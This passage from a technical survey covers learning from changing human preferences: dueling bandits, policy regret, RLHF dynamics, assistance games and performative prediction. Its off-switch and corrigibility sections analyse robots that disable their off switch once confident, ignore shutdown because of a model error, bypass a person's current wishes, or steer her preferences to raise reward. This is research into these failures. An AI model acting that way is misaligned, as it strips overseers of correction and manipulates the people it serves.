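Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, begin by bounding static regret by order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors, for any sequence of preference matrices. Low static regret therefore doesn't require a fixed oracle, but the guarantee is weak if no single answer is good for long. Their algorithm runs two copies of a standard bandit method against each other. When an answer wins, the copy that picked it raises its weight, and the increase is larger if that copy rarely picks the answer.

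To track changing preferences, Saha and Gupta give every answer a small share of the total weight in each round, so an answer that has lost for a long time can regain weight quickly. If preferences stay constant within each of $S$ stretches, dynamic regret is of order $\sqrt{SKT}$. For Nadia's flip, with $K=2$ and $S=2$, this is 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Always giving A would result in a regret of 2,000.

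The developer has to know $S$ to tune the method this well. Otherwise the bound is of order $S\sqrt{KT}$, which is 283 for one flip. With 50 stretches it is about 7,100, which exceeds the maximum possible regret of 5,000. The bound with $S$ known is 1,000 in that case. For gradual change, Saha and Gupta use a variation budget $V_T$, the sum over rounds of the largest change in any win probability. The regret is of order $V_T^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. They prove that when $S$ or $V_T$ is known, no method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors.

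Kleine Buening and Saha remove the need to know $S$. They also count only changes in the Condorcet winner, the answer that beats every other answer more than half the time. If the second- and third-best answers swap places in every round, the matrix changes $T$ times but the winner never does, and such changes shouldn't make the problem much harder. Their algorithm eliminates answers that lose too often, but at random times it brings them all back for a while to check whether one has improved. Detecting a change therefore requires showing people answers that look worse on current estimates. The algorithm restarts if no good answer is left.

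A learner that sees only comparisons cannot always safely ignore small changes in preferences. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (2023) constructs a problem with three answers in which preferences switch at random between two matrices. The second answer is always close to the best, so by definition no significant shift ever occurs. But the switches cancel out, so every comparison looks like a fair coin toss and no learner can tell the second answer from the third, which is much worse.

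A result for linear rewards shows where the exponent $2/3$ comes from. In *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) study rewards of the form $\theta_t\cdot a$, where $a$ is the feature vector of the chosen action. The learner observes a noisy reward instead of a comparison. Their variation budget $P_T$ is the total distance that $\theta$ moves. They divide the rounds into blocks of length $D$ and restart the learner at the start of each block.

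Within a block, the learner treats $\theta$ as constant. If $\theta$ moves a total distance $P_I$ in the block, this assumption misjudges any reward by at most a multiple of $P_I$. The block's regret is therefore of order $\sqrt D+D\,P_I$, where the first term is the ordinary cost of learning. Adding up the $T/D$ blocks gives

$$\frac{T}{\sqrt D}+D\,P_T.$$

The two terms balance when $D=(T/P_T)^{2/3}$, and the total is then of order $T^{2/3}P_T^{1/3}$. Over 10,000 rounds with a budget of 1, the blocks are 464 rounds long and the regret is about 464. The best earlier bound for options that vary freely from round to round was of order $T^{3/4}P_T^{1/4}$, which is 1,000 in this example.

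These figures leave out the number of features $d$. The full bound is of order $d\sqrt T+d^{5/6}T^{2/3}P_T^{1/3}$, for action vectors of length at most 1. With the 4,096 features of a small language model, $d^{5/6}$ is 1,024, and the first term alone exceeds $T$ until about 17 million rounds. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed $T$ and the bound is uninformative before then. The developer also has to know $P_T$ or add a layer that tries different block lengths. Son and colleagues' offline bound for NS-DPO likewise uses a known budget, but it covers only the policy for the final date.

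### Treating change as imperfect feedback

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, keep one ideal oracle and let the actual labels deviate from it. In each round, $M$ sources, such as annotators or automated judges, compare the learner's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. For each source, the differences between its choice probabilities and the oracle's may add up to at most $\omega$ over all $T$ rounds. Regret is then of order

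$$\sqrt{\frac TM}+\omega,$$

and no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors. Additional sources reduce the first term, which comes from random errors, but not the second.

A learner that ignores the deviations, pooling all labels equally and calculating its confidence sets as if the only errors were random, can have regret of order $\omega\sqrt T$. With $T=10{,}000$, $M=4$ and $\omega=10$, this is 1,000, compared with 60 for the better method. Shi and colleagues avoid the extra factor by giving less weight to rounds in which the learner was uncertain, so that a biased label there can't shift the estimate much.

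The deviations may depend on what the learner has done, so the theorem covers some label changes that the learner causes. But regret is defined relative to the ideal oracle, which never changes. If that oracle represents Nadia's preference before the flip, her labels deviate from it by 0.8 in each of the last 5,000 rounds, so $\omega$ is 4,000. A learner that kept giving her A after the flip would still have low regret. The budget works for mistaken labels, but it also counts a real change of mind as a mistake.

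### When the person can correct the answer

The bounds for dueling bandits assume noisy votes. If a person reports the right answer after every mistake, the learner can adapt much faster. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that remembers a user's preferences and asks when it is unsure what to do. A round counts as a mistake if the assistant doesn't choose the best action for the user's current preference.

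Suppose the assistant remembers that Nadia likes Coke, but she now prefers Sprite. It has no reason to ask, so it keeps bringing her Coke. Liang and colleagues prove that if preferences can switch and the assistant gets no feedback after acting, the expected number of mistakes over $T$ rounds can be of order $T$. If the assistant updates its memory after the first mistake following each switch, $K$ switches cause at most order $K$ mistakes, regardless of $T$.

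The second result is much better than $\sqrt{SKT}$ because a correction such as "I like Sprite now" names the right action and is never wrong, so it contains far more information than a vote. The proof also assumes that the user corrects the first mistake every time. If a tenth of the corrections were accidental, a single correction would no longer be enough to overwrite a memory safely.

The negative result depends on the assistant asking only when the situation is ambiguous, and confidence in an outdated preference doesn't count as ambiguity. An assistant that occasionally checked preferences it was confident about could detect a change before acting on the old preference, much as Kleine Buening and Saha's algorithm does when it brings back eliminated answers.

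Asking questions before acting solves a different problem, which is ambiguity. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the $T$ rounds is ambiguous, an assistant that never asks makes on the order of $\gamma T$ mistakes. Asking $k$ questions, each of which splits the remaining possibilities evenly into $m$ groups, reduces this to the order of $\gamma T m^{-k}$.

### When the learner causes the change

Hu and colleagues assume that the change in preferences is exogenous, or oblivious, meaning that the whole path of $\theta$ is settled before the first round. But they let the available actions depend on the past, as when an advertising system is not allowed to show someone the same advertisement too often. The learner can therefore affect which options it has, but not how much people like them.

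If the learner's own policy changes preferences, ordinary regret compares the wrong things. Let $r_t(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t)$ be the reward in round $t$ after the developer has deployed $\pi_1$ to $\pi_t$. Ordinary static regret is

$$\max_\pi\sum_{t=1}^T\Big[r_t(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_{t-1},\pi)-r_t(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t)\Big].$$

The alternative $\pi$ faces the preferences that the learner's own policies produced. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose policy regret instead:

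$$\max_\pi\sum_{t=1}^T\Big[r_t(\pi,\dots,\pi)-r_t(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ faces the preferences that would have developed if the developer had used it from the start.

For example, suppose Nadia's taste depends on the answer she saw the day before. After A, she scores A at 1 and B at 0. After B, she scores A at 2 and B at 3. A chatbot that always gives A earns 1 point a day. On the preferences she actually had, B would have earned 0, so ordinary regret is zero. But a chatbot that always gave B would have earned 3 points a day from the second day on, so policy regret is about $2T$. (This assumes that scores under the two tastes are comparable.)

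Dynamic regret doesn't solve the problem, because it also uses the preferences that occurred. After the first day, A is always the best answer for the taste that the previous day's A produced, so the chatbot has almost no dynamic regret.

Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret if the environment can respond to the entire past. To see why, suppose the first answer Nadia sees permanently fixes her preferences, and the learner can't determine in advance which first answer leads to the better outcome. If it chooses wrongly, it loses reward in every later round and can't undo the choice.

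A guarantee is possible if the environment depends only on the last $m$ rounds. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) describes an oblivious sequence as the case $m=0$, where ordinary regret is meaningful, and explains how Arora and colleagues handle larger $m$. The learner keeps the same policy for a batch of more than $m$ rounds and treats the batch as a single round. After the first $m$ rounds, the environment responds only to the current policy.

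Batches reduce how often the learner can adapt. Suppose an algorithm's ordinary regret is $\sqrt T$ and each batch has $B$ rounds. There are $T/B$ batches, and each can add at most $B$ to the regret, so the regret from learning is about $B\sqrt{T/B}=\sqrt{TB}$. The first $m$ rounds of each batch add at most another $mT/B$ in total. With $T=10{,}000$ and $m=10$, batches of 100 rounds make both terms 1,000, compared with 100 for ordinary regret. When $B$ is chosen to balance the two terms, as it is here, the total regret is of order $m^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

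The developer must also know an upper bound on $m$. That may be reasonable for a game with a short memory, but nobody knows how long a year of talking to a chatbot keeps affecting Nadia's preferences, and a batch would have to last longer than that effect.

### Oscillation and collapse with fixed preferences

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy can keep changing from round to round and never settle even when people's preferences are fixed, so this instability does not by itself show that preferences are changing. The paper studies identity preference optimization (IPO), which maximizes a policy's average probability of beating a sampled answer, minus the KL penalty, and derives similar results for DPO.

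In each round of their model, people compare answers from a mixture $\mu_t=\lambda\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\mu_0$, where $\lambda$ is the share from the current policy and $\mu_0$ is a fixed source. The reference is also a mixture, in which $\kappa=0$ keeps the original model and $\kappa=1$ replaces it with the latest policy. The next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{\kappa}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\kappa}\exp\!\Big(\frac{P(y\succ\mu_t)}{\beta}\Big).$$

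The win probabilities $P$ are exact and never change.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability $\tfrac12+c$. As Munos and colleagues' example of such a cycle showed, training towards the strongest answer can make a different one the strongest. With a uniform reference and a uniform $\mu_0$, giving each answer a third of the time is an equilibrium. But Chen and colleagues prove that the policy oscillates around it without converging, from any nearby starting point, if

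$$\kappa^2+\frac{c^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1.$$

In Munos and colleagues' example, each majority is two-thirds, so $c=\tfrac16$. Let all the answers come from the current policy, with $\beta=0.1$. If the reference stays fixed, the left-hand side is 0.93 and a policy near the equilibrium returns to it slowly. If the reference is an even mixture of old and new, the left-hand side is 1.18 and the policy oscillates. If the reference is fully refreshed, the policy oscillates for every value of $\beta$.

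Sampling less from the current policy, strengthening the penalty or keeping more of the original reference all make the process more stable. For any preference matrix, Chen and colleagues prove convergence to a single policy if

$$\kappa+\frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\big\|P-\tfrac12\big\|_2<1,$$

where the norm measures how far the win probabilities are from one half.

Preferences without cycles can cause a collapse instead. The result covers strongly transitive preferences, including Bradley-Terry preferences, in which the gap between two answers is at least as wide as any gap between answers ranked between them. With a fully refreshed reference, the policy eventually gives only the top answer. For example, if A beats B just 55% of the time, A's win rate is 0.05 higher than B's whatever the policy does, so with $\beta=0.1$ each round multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.5}$. After 20 rounds from equal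 odds, the policy gives A 99.995% of the time. Keeping part of the original reference prevents a complete collapse, but the policy can still come very close if $\lambda/(\beta(1-\kappa))$ is large.

Chen and colleagues also ran these updates on preference matrices built from HelpSteer, Nvidia's dataset of human ratings. Using four answers per prompt, they found 118 matrices with cycles and 4,924 that were strongly transitive. Over 3,000 rounds, refreshing the reference more or increasing $\lambda/\beta$ produced stronger oscillations on average for the matrices with cycles and more concentrated policies for the strongly transitive ones.

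The experiment supports the theory of the updates, but it doesn't show how often people's preferences form cycles. The researchers compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, such as correctness for one pair and verbosity for another, which can create a cycle that no rater expressed. They also calculated the policies directly from the matrices instead of training a language model.

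A change in the policy, or in the ranking of its answers, is therefore weak evidence that people's preferences have changed. Repeating the same comparisons, as Keswani and colleagues did, is a better test, because with a fixed oracle the expected vote shares stay the same however much the policy changes.

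## The static reward parameter in assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and a machine both act and receive the same reward, but only the person knows how to calculate it. The preference oracle in online RLHF, by contrast, only answers queries. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard definition of assistance games, and many researchers still call them CIRL after its title.

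### A shared reward that only the human knows

At the start, chance draws an initial state $s_0$ and a reward parameter $\theta$ from a joint distribution $P_0$. The human sees $\theta$, while the robot knows only $P_0$. At each step both see the state and choose actions $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$, and the next state follows the law $T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t)$. The best pair of policies maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big].$$

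The parameter $\theta$ is time-invariant and exogenous because $T$ produces a new state of the world but never a new $\theta$. The definition calls the parameters static to distinguish them from the changing state.

Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In the paper's main example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the human, Nadia, has $\theta=0.49$. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9, whereas if she made one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. Nadia does better to make one of each, because she gives up 0.02 in the first step and gains 4.1 in the second. In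 simulated navigation tasks with 500 random reward parameters, demonstrations chosen to teach also led to lower robot regret than expert demonstrations did.

Teaching is useful here because the $\theta$ that Nadia demonstrates is also the one used to evaluate the robot's work. Suppose the robot knows that $\theta=0.3$, but her $\theta$ may change to 0.7 before it starts. Ninety staples are worth 63 if $\theta$ stays the same and 27 if it changes. Fifty of each are worth 50 either way, so that is the better choice if the probability of a change exceeds 36%. A robot that follows the definition assigns zero probability to that change.

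### A hidden state that never moves

Finding the best policies for two cooperating players with different information is extremely hard in general, and known methods can take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that CIRL is easier. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, and who gives each player a rule for turning private information into an action. The only private information is $\theta$. The coordinator therefore faces a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem for a single decision-maker in which part of the state is hidden. The hidden state is the pair $(s,\theta)$, and it changes according to

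$$P(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a^H,a^R)=T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)\,\mathbf 1[\theta'=\theta].$$

The last factor is 1 if $\theta$ stays the same and 0 otherwise.

By the theorem, this process needs only $|\mathcal S|\cdot|\Theta|$ hidden states, and every pair of policies has a counterpart in it with the same expected reward. Some optimal robot policy therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$. The theorem doesn't establish that the robot will learn $\theta$ or that a real person would follow the coordinator's rule. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can program that rule into people.

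The reduction doesn't need a static $\theta$. If $\theta$ changes by a known rule $K(\theta'\mid\theta)$, Nadia's current preference is the only private information relevant to the future, so the coordinator doesn't need to track her earlier ones. Replacing the indicator with $K$ leaves the number of hidden states unchanged. However, the robot's belief behaves very differently.

### Ten observations and their reversal

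With a static $\theta$ and a human whose policy depends only on the state and $\theta$, the robot updates its belief $b_t$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta)\propto b_t(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H_t\mid s_t,\theta).$$

As in inverse reinforcement learning, the probabilities multiply, so old observations count as much as new ones. If $\theta$ can change, the robot must also allow for a change after each observation:

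$$b_{t+1}(\theta')\propto\sum_\theta K(\theta'\mid\theta)\,b_t(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H_t\mid s_t,\theta).$$

Suppose Nadia prefers either long or short answers, the robot starts with even odds, and each of her actions favours one of the two by 3 to 1. After ten observations in favour of long answers, a static learner has odds of $3^{10}=59{,}049$ to 1. A learner that assumes her preference has a 1% chance of changing at each step has odds of 197 to 1. More such observations can't raise its odds much above 198 to 1, because the possibility of change then lowers the odds at each step by about as much as the observation raises them. The table shows what happens if Nadia's behaviour then starts to favour short answers. The odds are those just after the latest observation.

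| Contrary observations | Odds for long answers, static θ | Odds for long answers, 1% chance of change |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 59,049 to 1 | 197 to 1 |
| 1 | 19,683 to 1 | 22 to 1 |
| 4 | 729 to 1 | 1 to 1.6 |
| 7 | 27 to 1 | 1 to 36 |
| 10 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 170 |

The static learner needs ten contrary observations to return to even odds, and would need a thousand if it had first seen a thousand in favour. The other learner reverses its belief after four contrary observations, no matter how long Nadia had preferred long answers, but it is also easier to mislead. If her preference never changes but only three in four of her actions reflect it, any four consecutive actions have a 1 in 256 chance of all pointing the wrong way.

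### Deference runs out with uncertainty

Assistance games attracted attention in AI safety because they seemed to give a machine a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot considering an action whose value to the human, $U$, it doesn't know. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow the action or switch the robot off.

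If the human is rational, she allows the action exactly when $U\ge0$. Waiting is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, which is never less than the value of acting at once or switching off, and is strictly more if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. This holds only because the human's choice carries information about $U$. If the switch were pressed at random, regardless of $U$, waiting would never be worth more than the better of the other two options.

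The formula for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ shows what happens when people make mistakes. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows the action, and let $C$ be the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The gain from waiting is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

The first term is the value of what her choice reveals, and the second is what the robot would lose if her corrections were random. If the human is error-prone, the first term vanishes as $\sigma$ goes to zero but the second does not, so a robot that is certain does better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think this is always wrong. They argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

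*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the choice as depending on the robot's confidence in its own decision and in the human's. A two-valued example makes the comparison exact. Let the action be worth 1 if Nadia prefers long answers and −1 if she prefers short ones. The robot gives the first case probability $p\ge\tfrac12$, and Nadia gives the wrong instruction with probability $\eta$. Acting at once is worth $2p-1$, and waiting is worth $p(1-\eta)-(1-p)\eta=p-\eta$. The gain from waiting is therefore

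$$(p-\eta)-(2p-1)=(1-p)-\eta.$$

The robot defers to Nadia only while it is more likely to be wrong than she is. If she errs 2% of the time, it stops deferring once its odds of being right exceed 49 to 1. Both learners in the table pass that threshold after four consistent observations, the static learner at 81 to 1 and the learner that allows for change at 58 to 1. If Nadia changes her mind after ten observations in favour of long answers, the learner that allows for change defers again after one contrary observation, while the static learner does so only after seven.

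Critics including the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky call the loss of deference through learning "fully updated deference", according to a comment on the LessWrong forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*. If the robot has learned $\theta$ correctly and $\theta$ can't change, its certainty may be harmless, so a static $\theta$ makes the end of uncertainty look like success. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that uncertainty is necessary for deference when the human is boundedly rational.

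A designer could keep the robot uncertain by exaggerating the chance that the reward parameter changes, but the robot would then create less value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot in a version of their game created the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior, and that the loss from exaggerating uncertainty grew with the number of actions available.

### More rounds, costly questions and wrong models

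The off-switch theorem also covers only one decision. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* extends the game to 100 rounds with two actions, worth −1 and 1. If the robot proposes the −1 action and Nadia tells it to shut down, it does better by staying on and proposing the other action in the next round. Giving her a third reply, "wait", removes this reason to ignore her, because she can then keep "shut down" for cases where no action is worth taking.

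In the original game, asking the human carries no penalty, and the off switch is the robot's only source of information about $\theta$. If asking carries a penalty, the robot will sometimes act without asking while still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the robot can learn about $\theta$ in other ways, it might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

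In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens if the robot's model contains an error. In his game, $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2-52\theta$. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates $2+52\theta$ instead. This exceeds 1 for both values of $\theta$, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human says and whatever it has learned. In the 5% of games where the robot is faulty and $\theta=1$, the reward is −50, which lowers the expected reward by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so no human strategy has a positive expected reward.

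Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to follow it. Forcing the robot to obey the instruction raises the achievable expected reward to 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid the state in which the instruction is available. Adding reward to make the robot indifferent to shutdown is no more reliable, since even a small gain from avoiding that state would lead the robot to avoid it.

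Carey also keeps $\theta$ static, but his argument applies to a $\theta$ that changes. A robot that assumes a static $\theta$ gives zero probability to every history in which Nadia changes her mind, so once she does, none of its hypotheses describes the whole history. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) studies a similar game in which $\theta$ is part of the hidden state but only the world state changes. As Carey explains, its theorem that a robot can't lower the expected reward by departing from orders requires a correct belief about $\theta$, and a static learner no longer has one when preferences change.

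The same paper proposes a safeguard against wrong models. The robot obeys for a fixed number of steps, then checks whether its model predicted the orders accurately. If the model did, the robot acts on its own judgment from then on. If Nadia changes her mind after the check, the robot won't detect it. Repeating the check would catch the change if she still gives orders and the robot can interpret them correctly.

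Carey would prefer a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, and which works even when the rest of the system is wrong. Such a module wouldn't depend on the robot's beliefs about $\theta$, so preference change alone couldn't disable it. Carey also requires that the robot have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, but doesn't construct a system that meets this requirement. *Human Control* (2023) concluded that no algorithm had yet given a system an incentive to accept corrective instructions across plausible toy examples.

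### If preferences change on their own

Exogenous change can strengthen the case for deference, since it keeps renewing the robot's uncertainty. Return to the action worth 1 or −1, and suppose that Nadia never errs but each question costs 0.1 points. With a static $\theta$, one answer settles the matter and the robot never needs to ask again. With a 1% chance of change per step, the probability that her preference differs $n$ steps after an answer is

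$$\frac{1-0.98^n}{2}.$$

This first exceeds 0.1 at the twelfth step, so a robot that considers only its next action asks again then. One that looks further ahead would ask sooner, because each answer stays useful for several steps.

The robot still defers only if the preference Nadia uses to decide is also the one used to evaluate the result. A static $\theta$ guarantees this because her preference can't change. Suppose instead that it can, that the action takes effect tomorrow, and that she would forbid it today, but the robot is 90% sure her taste will have reversed by then. Under tomorrow's preference, acting has an expected value of $0.9-0.1=0.8$ and waiting has a value of 0, so the robot bypasses her even though she makes no mistake about what she wants today.

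### If the robot can change the preference

If the robot's action can change $\theta$ according to $K(\theta'\mid\theta,a^R)$, and each step's reward is calculated using the $\theta$ of that step, the game still reduces to a POMDP. But the robot can then increase the total reward by changing what Nadia wants as well as by learning it.

Suppose she is equally likely to prefer long or short answers, the right length earns 1 point a day and the wrong one 0, and the robot can learn her taste only by asking. If she prefers short answers, each day of long ones has a 50% chance of converting her. A robot that always gives long answers without asking loses on average

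$$\tfrac12\big(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots\big)=1$$

point in total. If asking costs more than this, that robot does better than one that asks. Its uncertainty about $\theta$ still falls to zero, but only because it made one of the two possibilities true.

Knowing $\theta$ doesn't remove the robot's incentive to change the person's preference. If a person who prefers short answers gets at most 0.8 points a day and one who prefers long answers gets 1, a robot that takes two days on average to convert the first person forgoes 1.6 points. It then recovers them in eight days, assuming that scores under the two preferences are comparable. The off switch doesn't prevent this either, because Nadia decides by her current preference. If the robot changes her preference before it proposes the action, it can defer to her and she will approve. Whether reward under the new preference should count is a question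 about the objective, and it doesn't arise when $\theta$ is static.

A robot can influence a person without changing $\theta$. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) drops the assumption that people know their own $\theta$ and studies a robot that helps them discover it, partly by influencing how they learn. Someone organizing a desk, for example, may have to try several layouts to find out which one works. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), by contrast, lets the reward change with the behaviour of other agents and uses comparisons to learn how it changes.

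The largest practical assistance game in this literature keeps $\theta$ static. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a player build houses in the video game Minecraft. The parameter $\theta$ is the finished house, one of more than $10^{400}$ possibilities. The program draws it at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed throughout, and the assistant trains with a fixed model of the human player. In 1,000 test episodes with that model, the assistant cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the house from 71% to 80%.

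In one example the assistant builds the walls too high, the player breaks a block, and the assistant removes the other excess blocks. In the model, the broken block is evidence that the assistant had misjudged the goal, because the model can't represent a player who wanted high walls and then changed their mind. Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that assistance games remove the incentive for deception that RLHF can create, because the assistant's score depends on the true reward and not on human feedback. That argument covers an assistant that makes a bad house look good, but if the assistant could persuade the player to want a simpler house, it could raise its score without deceiving anyone about the result.

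### Preferences that change every round

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for a game in which $\theta_t$ can change every round. The human sees $\theta_t$ and acts. The assistant sees this action but not $\theta_t$, and responds. Both then observe a reward between 0 and 1. A chatbot usually learns less than this about its users. No world state carries over from one round to the next.

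The sequence of preferences can be arbitrary, but nature must fix all of it before play begins. The researchers measure $\alpha$-assistance regret,

$$\alpha\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^T r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t)-\sum_{t=1}^T r\big(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta_t\big).$$

The comparator is one fixed pair of policies, but it can still follow a changing preference, because $\pi_H$ chooses the human's action from the current $\theta_t$ and $\pi_A$ responds to that action. Only the code the two players use to communicate stays fixed. For example, Nadia might type a short question whenever she wants a short answer, and the assistant has to learn that her short questions call for short answers.

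Their algorithms have $\alpha=1-1/e\approx0.632$, so average reward eventually reaches at least about 63% of what the best pair would have obtained. The regret is of order $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithms and the numbers of actions. The human runs a planning algorithm that chooses policies for both players and follows her own part, while the assistant has to discover its part from the rewards. Tracking a plan that changes $p$ times adds regret of about $\sqrt{pT}$, and the plan changes about $\sqrt T$ times, which gives $\sqrt{\sqrt T\cdot T}=T^{3/4}$. If the players agree on a code in advance, the human can announce each new plan and the regret falls to order $\sqrt T$. For 10,000 rounds, the two rates are 1,000 and 100.

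Improving on 63% is computationally intractable. Suppose the human's action is only a signal, and each response by the assistant satisfies some preferences and not others. With $k$ signals, the assistant can use at most $k$ different responses, so the players must find the $k$ responses that together satisfy the most preferences. This is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard to approximate better than $1-1/e$. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can achieve low regret for a larger $\alpha$ unless RP = NP. Low regret here means regret that grows polynomially with the size of the game and as $T$ raised to a power below 1. RP = NP would mean that fast randomized algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most computer scientists doubt.

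The appendix shows why the sequence must be fixed in advance. It considers a game with $N\ge3$ preferences and $N-1$ signals, in which the players earn 1 point if the assistant names the current preference and 0 otherwise. Nature now chooses each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. Since the two players randomize independently given that history, nature can always find a preference that the assistant will name correctly with probability at most one half. In hindsight, a fixed code that leaves out the rarest preference would have been right at least $(N-1)/N$ of the time. The regret is therefore at least

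$$\Big(\frac{N-1}{N}-\frac12\Big)T=\frac{N-2}{2N}\,T,$$

or $T/6$ with three preferences and two signals. The result holds for every learning algorithm, however much computing time it has, and a similar bound holds for any number of signals from two to $N-1$.

The theorem measures regret against the full reward of the best pair ($\alpha=1$). The same argument also rules out the 63% guarantee when there are at least five preferences and one fewer signal than preferences, because $0.632\times\tfrac45\approx0.506$ is still more than one half.

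This impossibility theorem applies to an opponent that knows the players' probabilities and picks whichever preference they handle worst. Nadia's taste may depend on past answers without being chosen this way, and the theorem doesn't rule out learning in that case. Assistance regret also doesn't measure steering, because unlike policy regret, it uses the preferences that actually occurred.

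## Performative prediction and reinforcement learning, where the deployed model changes its own data

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call such predictions performative and study what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on data that the model has changed. Their theory allows for change caused by the model, which the static parameter of an assistance game rules out, but it also assumes certain conditions on how people respond.

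### The distribution map and repeated retraining

In this literature, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, not for what people want. The distribution map $\mathcal D(\theta)$ gives the distribution of the data $z$ that appear after the developer deploys $\theta$. For the bank, $z$ is an applicant's finances and whether they repay. For a chatbot, $z$ could be a comparison and its label.

Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's loss on a data point. Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the last one produced:

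$$\theta_{t+1}=G(\theta_t)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model, $\theta_{PS}=G(\theta_{PS})$. A performatively optimal model $\theta_{PO}$ minimizes the performative risk, $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$, in which $\theta$ determines both the predictions and the data. Retraining minimizes the loss on fixed data, so it doesn't account for the effect of $\theta$ on the data.

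### When retraining converges

The convergence theorem uses three numbers. The map has sensitivity $\varepsilon$ if

$$W_1\big(\mathcal D(\theta),\mathcal D(\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|_2,$$

where $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The loss is smooth with constant $L$ if its gradient changes at most $L$ times as fast as the parameters or the data. It is strongly convex with constant $m$ if it curves upwards at least as steeply as $\frac m2\|\theta\|^2$. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if

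$$\varepsilon<\frac mL,$$

repeated retraining converges to a unique performatively stable model. (They write the ratio as $\gamma/\beta$. Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ keep their earlier meanings, the discount factor and the strength of the KL penalty.)

The proof compares retraining from two starting models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Let $f$ and $f'$ be the expected losses on the data they produce. At the point $G(\theta')$ the gradient of $f'$ is zero, ignoring boundaries. The gradient of $f$ there can be at most $L\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$, because the two datasets differ by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$. Strong convexity then limits how far the minimum of $f$ can be from that point:

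$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\|\le\frac{\varepsilon L}{m}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

If $\varepsilon L/m=\tfrac12$, each round at least halves the distance to the stable model, and ten rounds reduce it about a thousandfold.

Without these conditions, retraining can fail:

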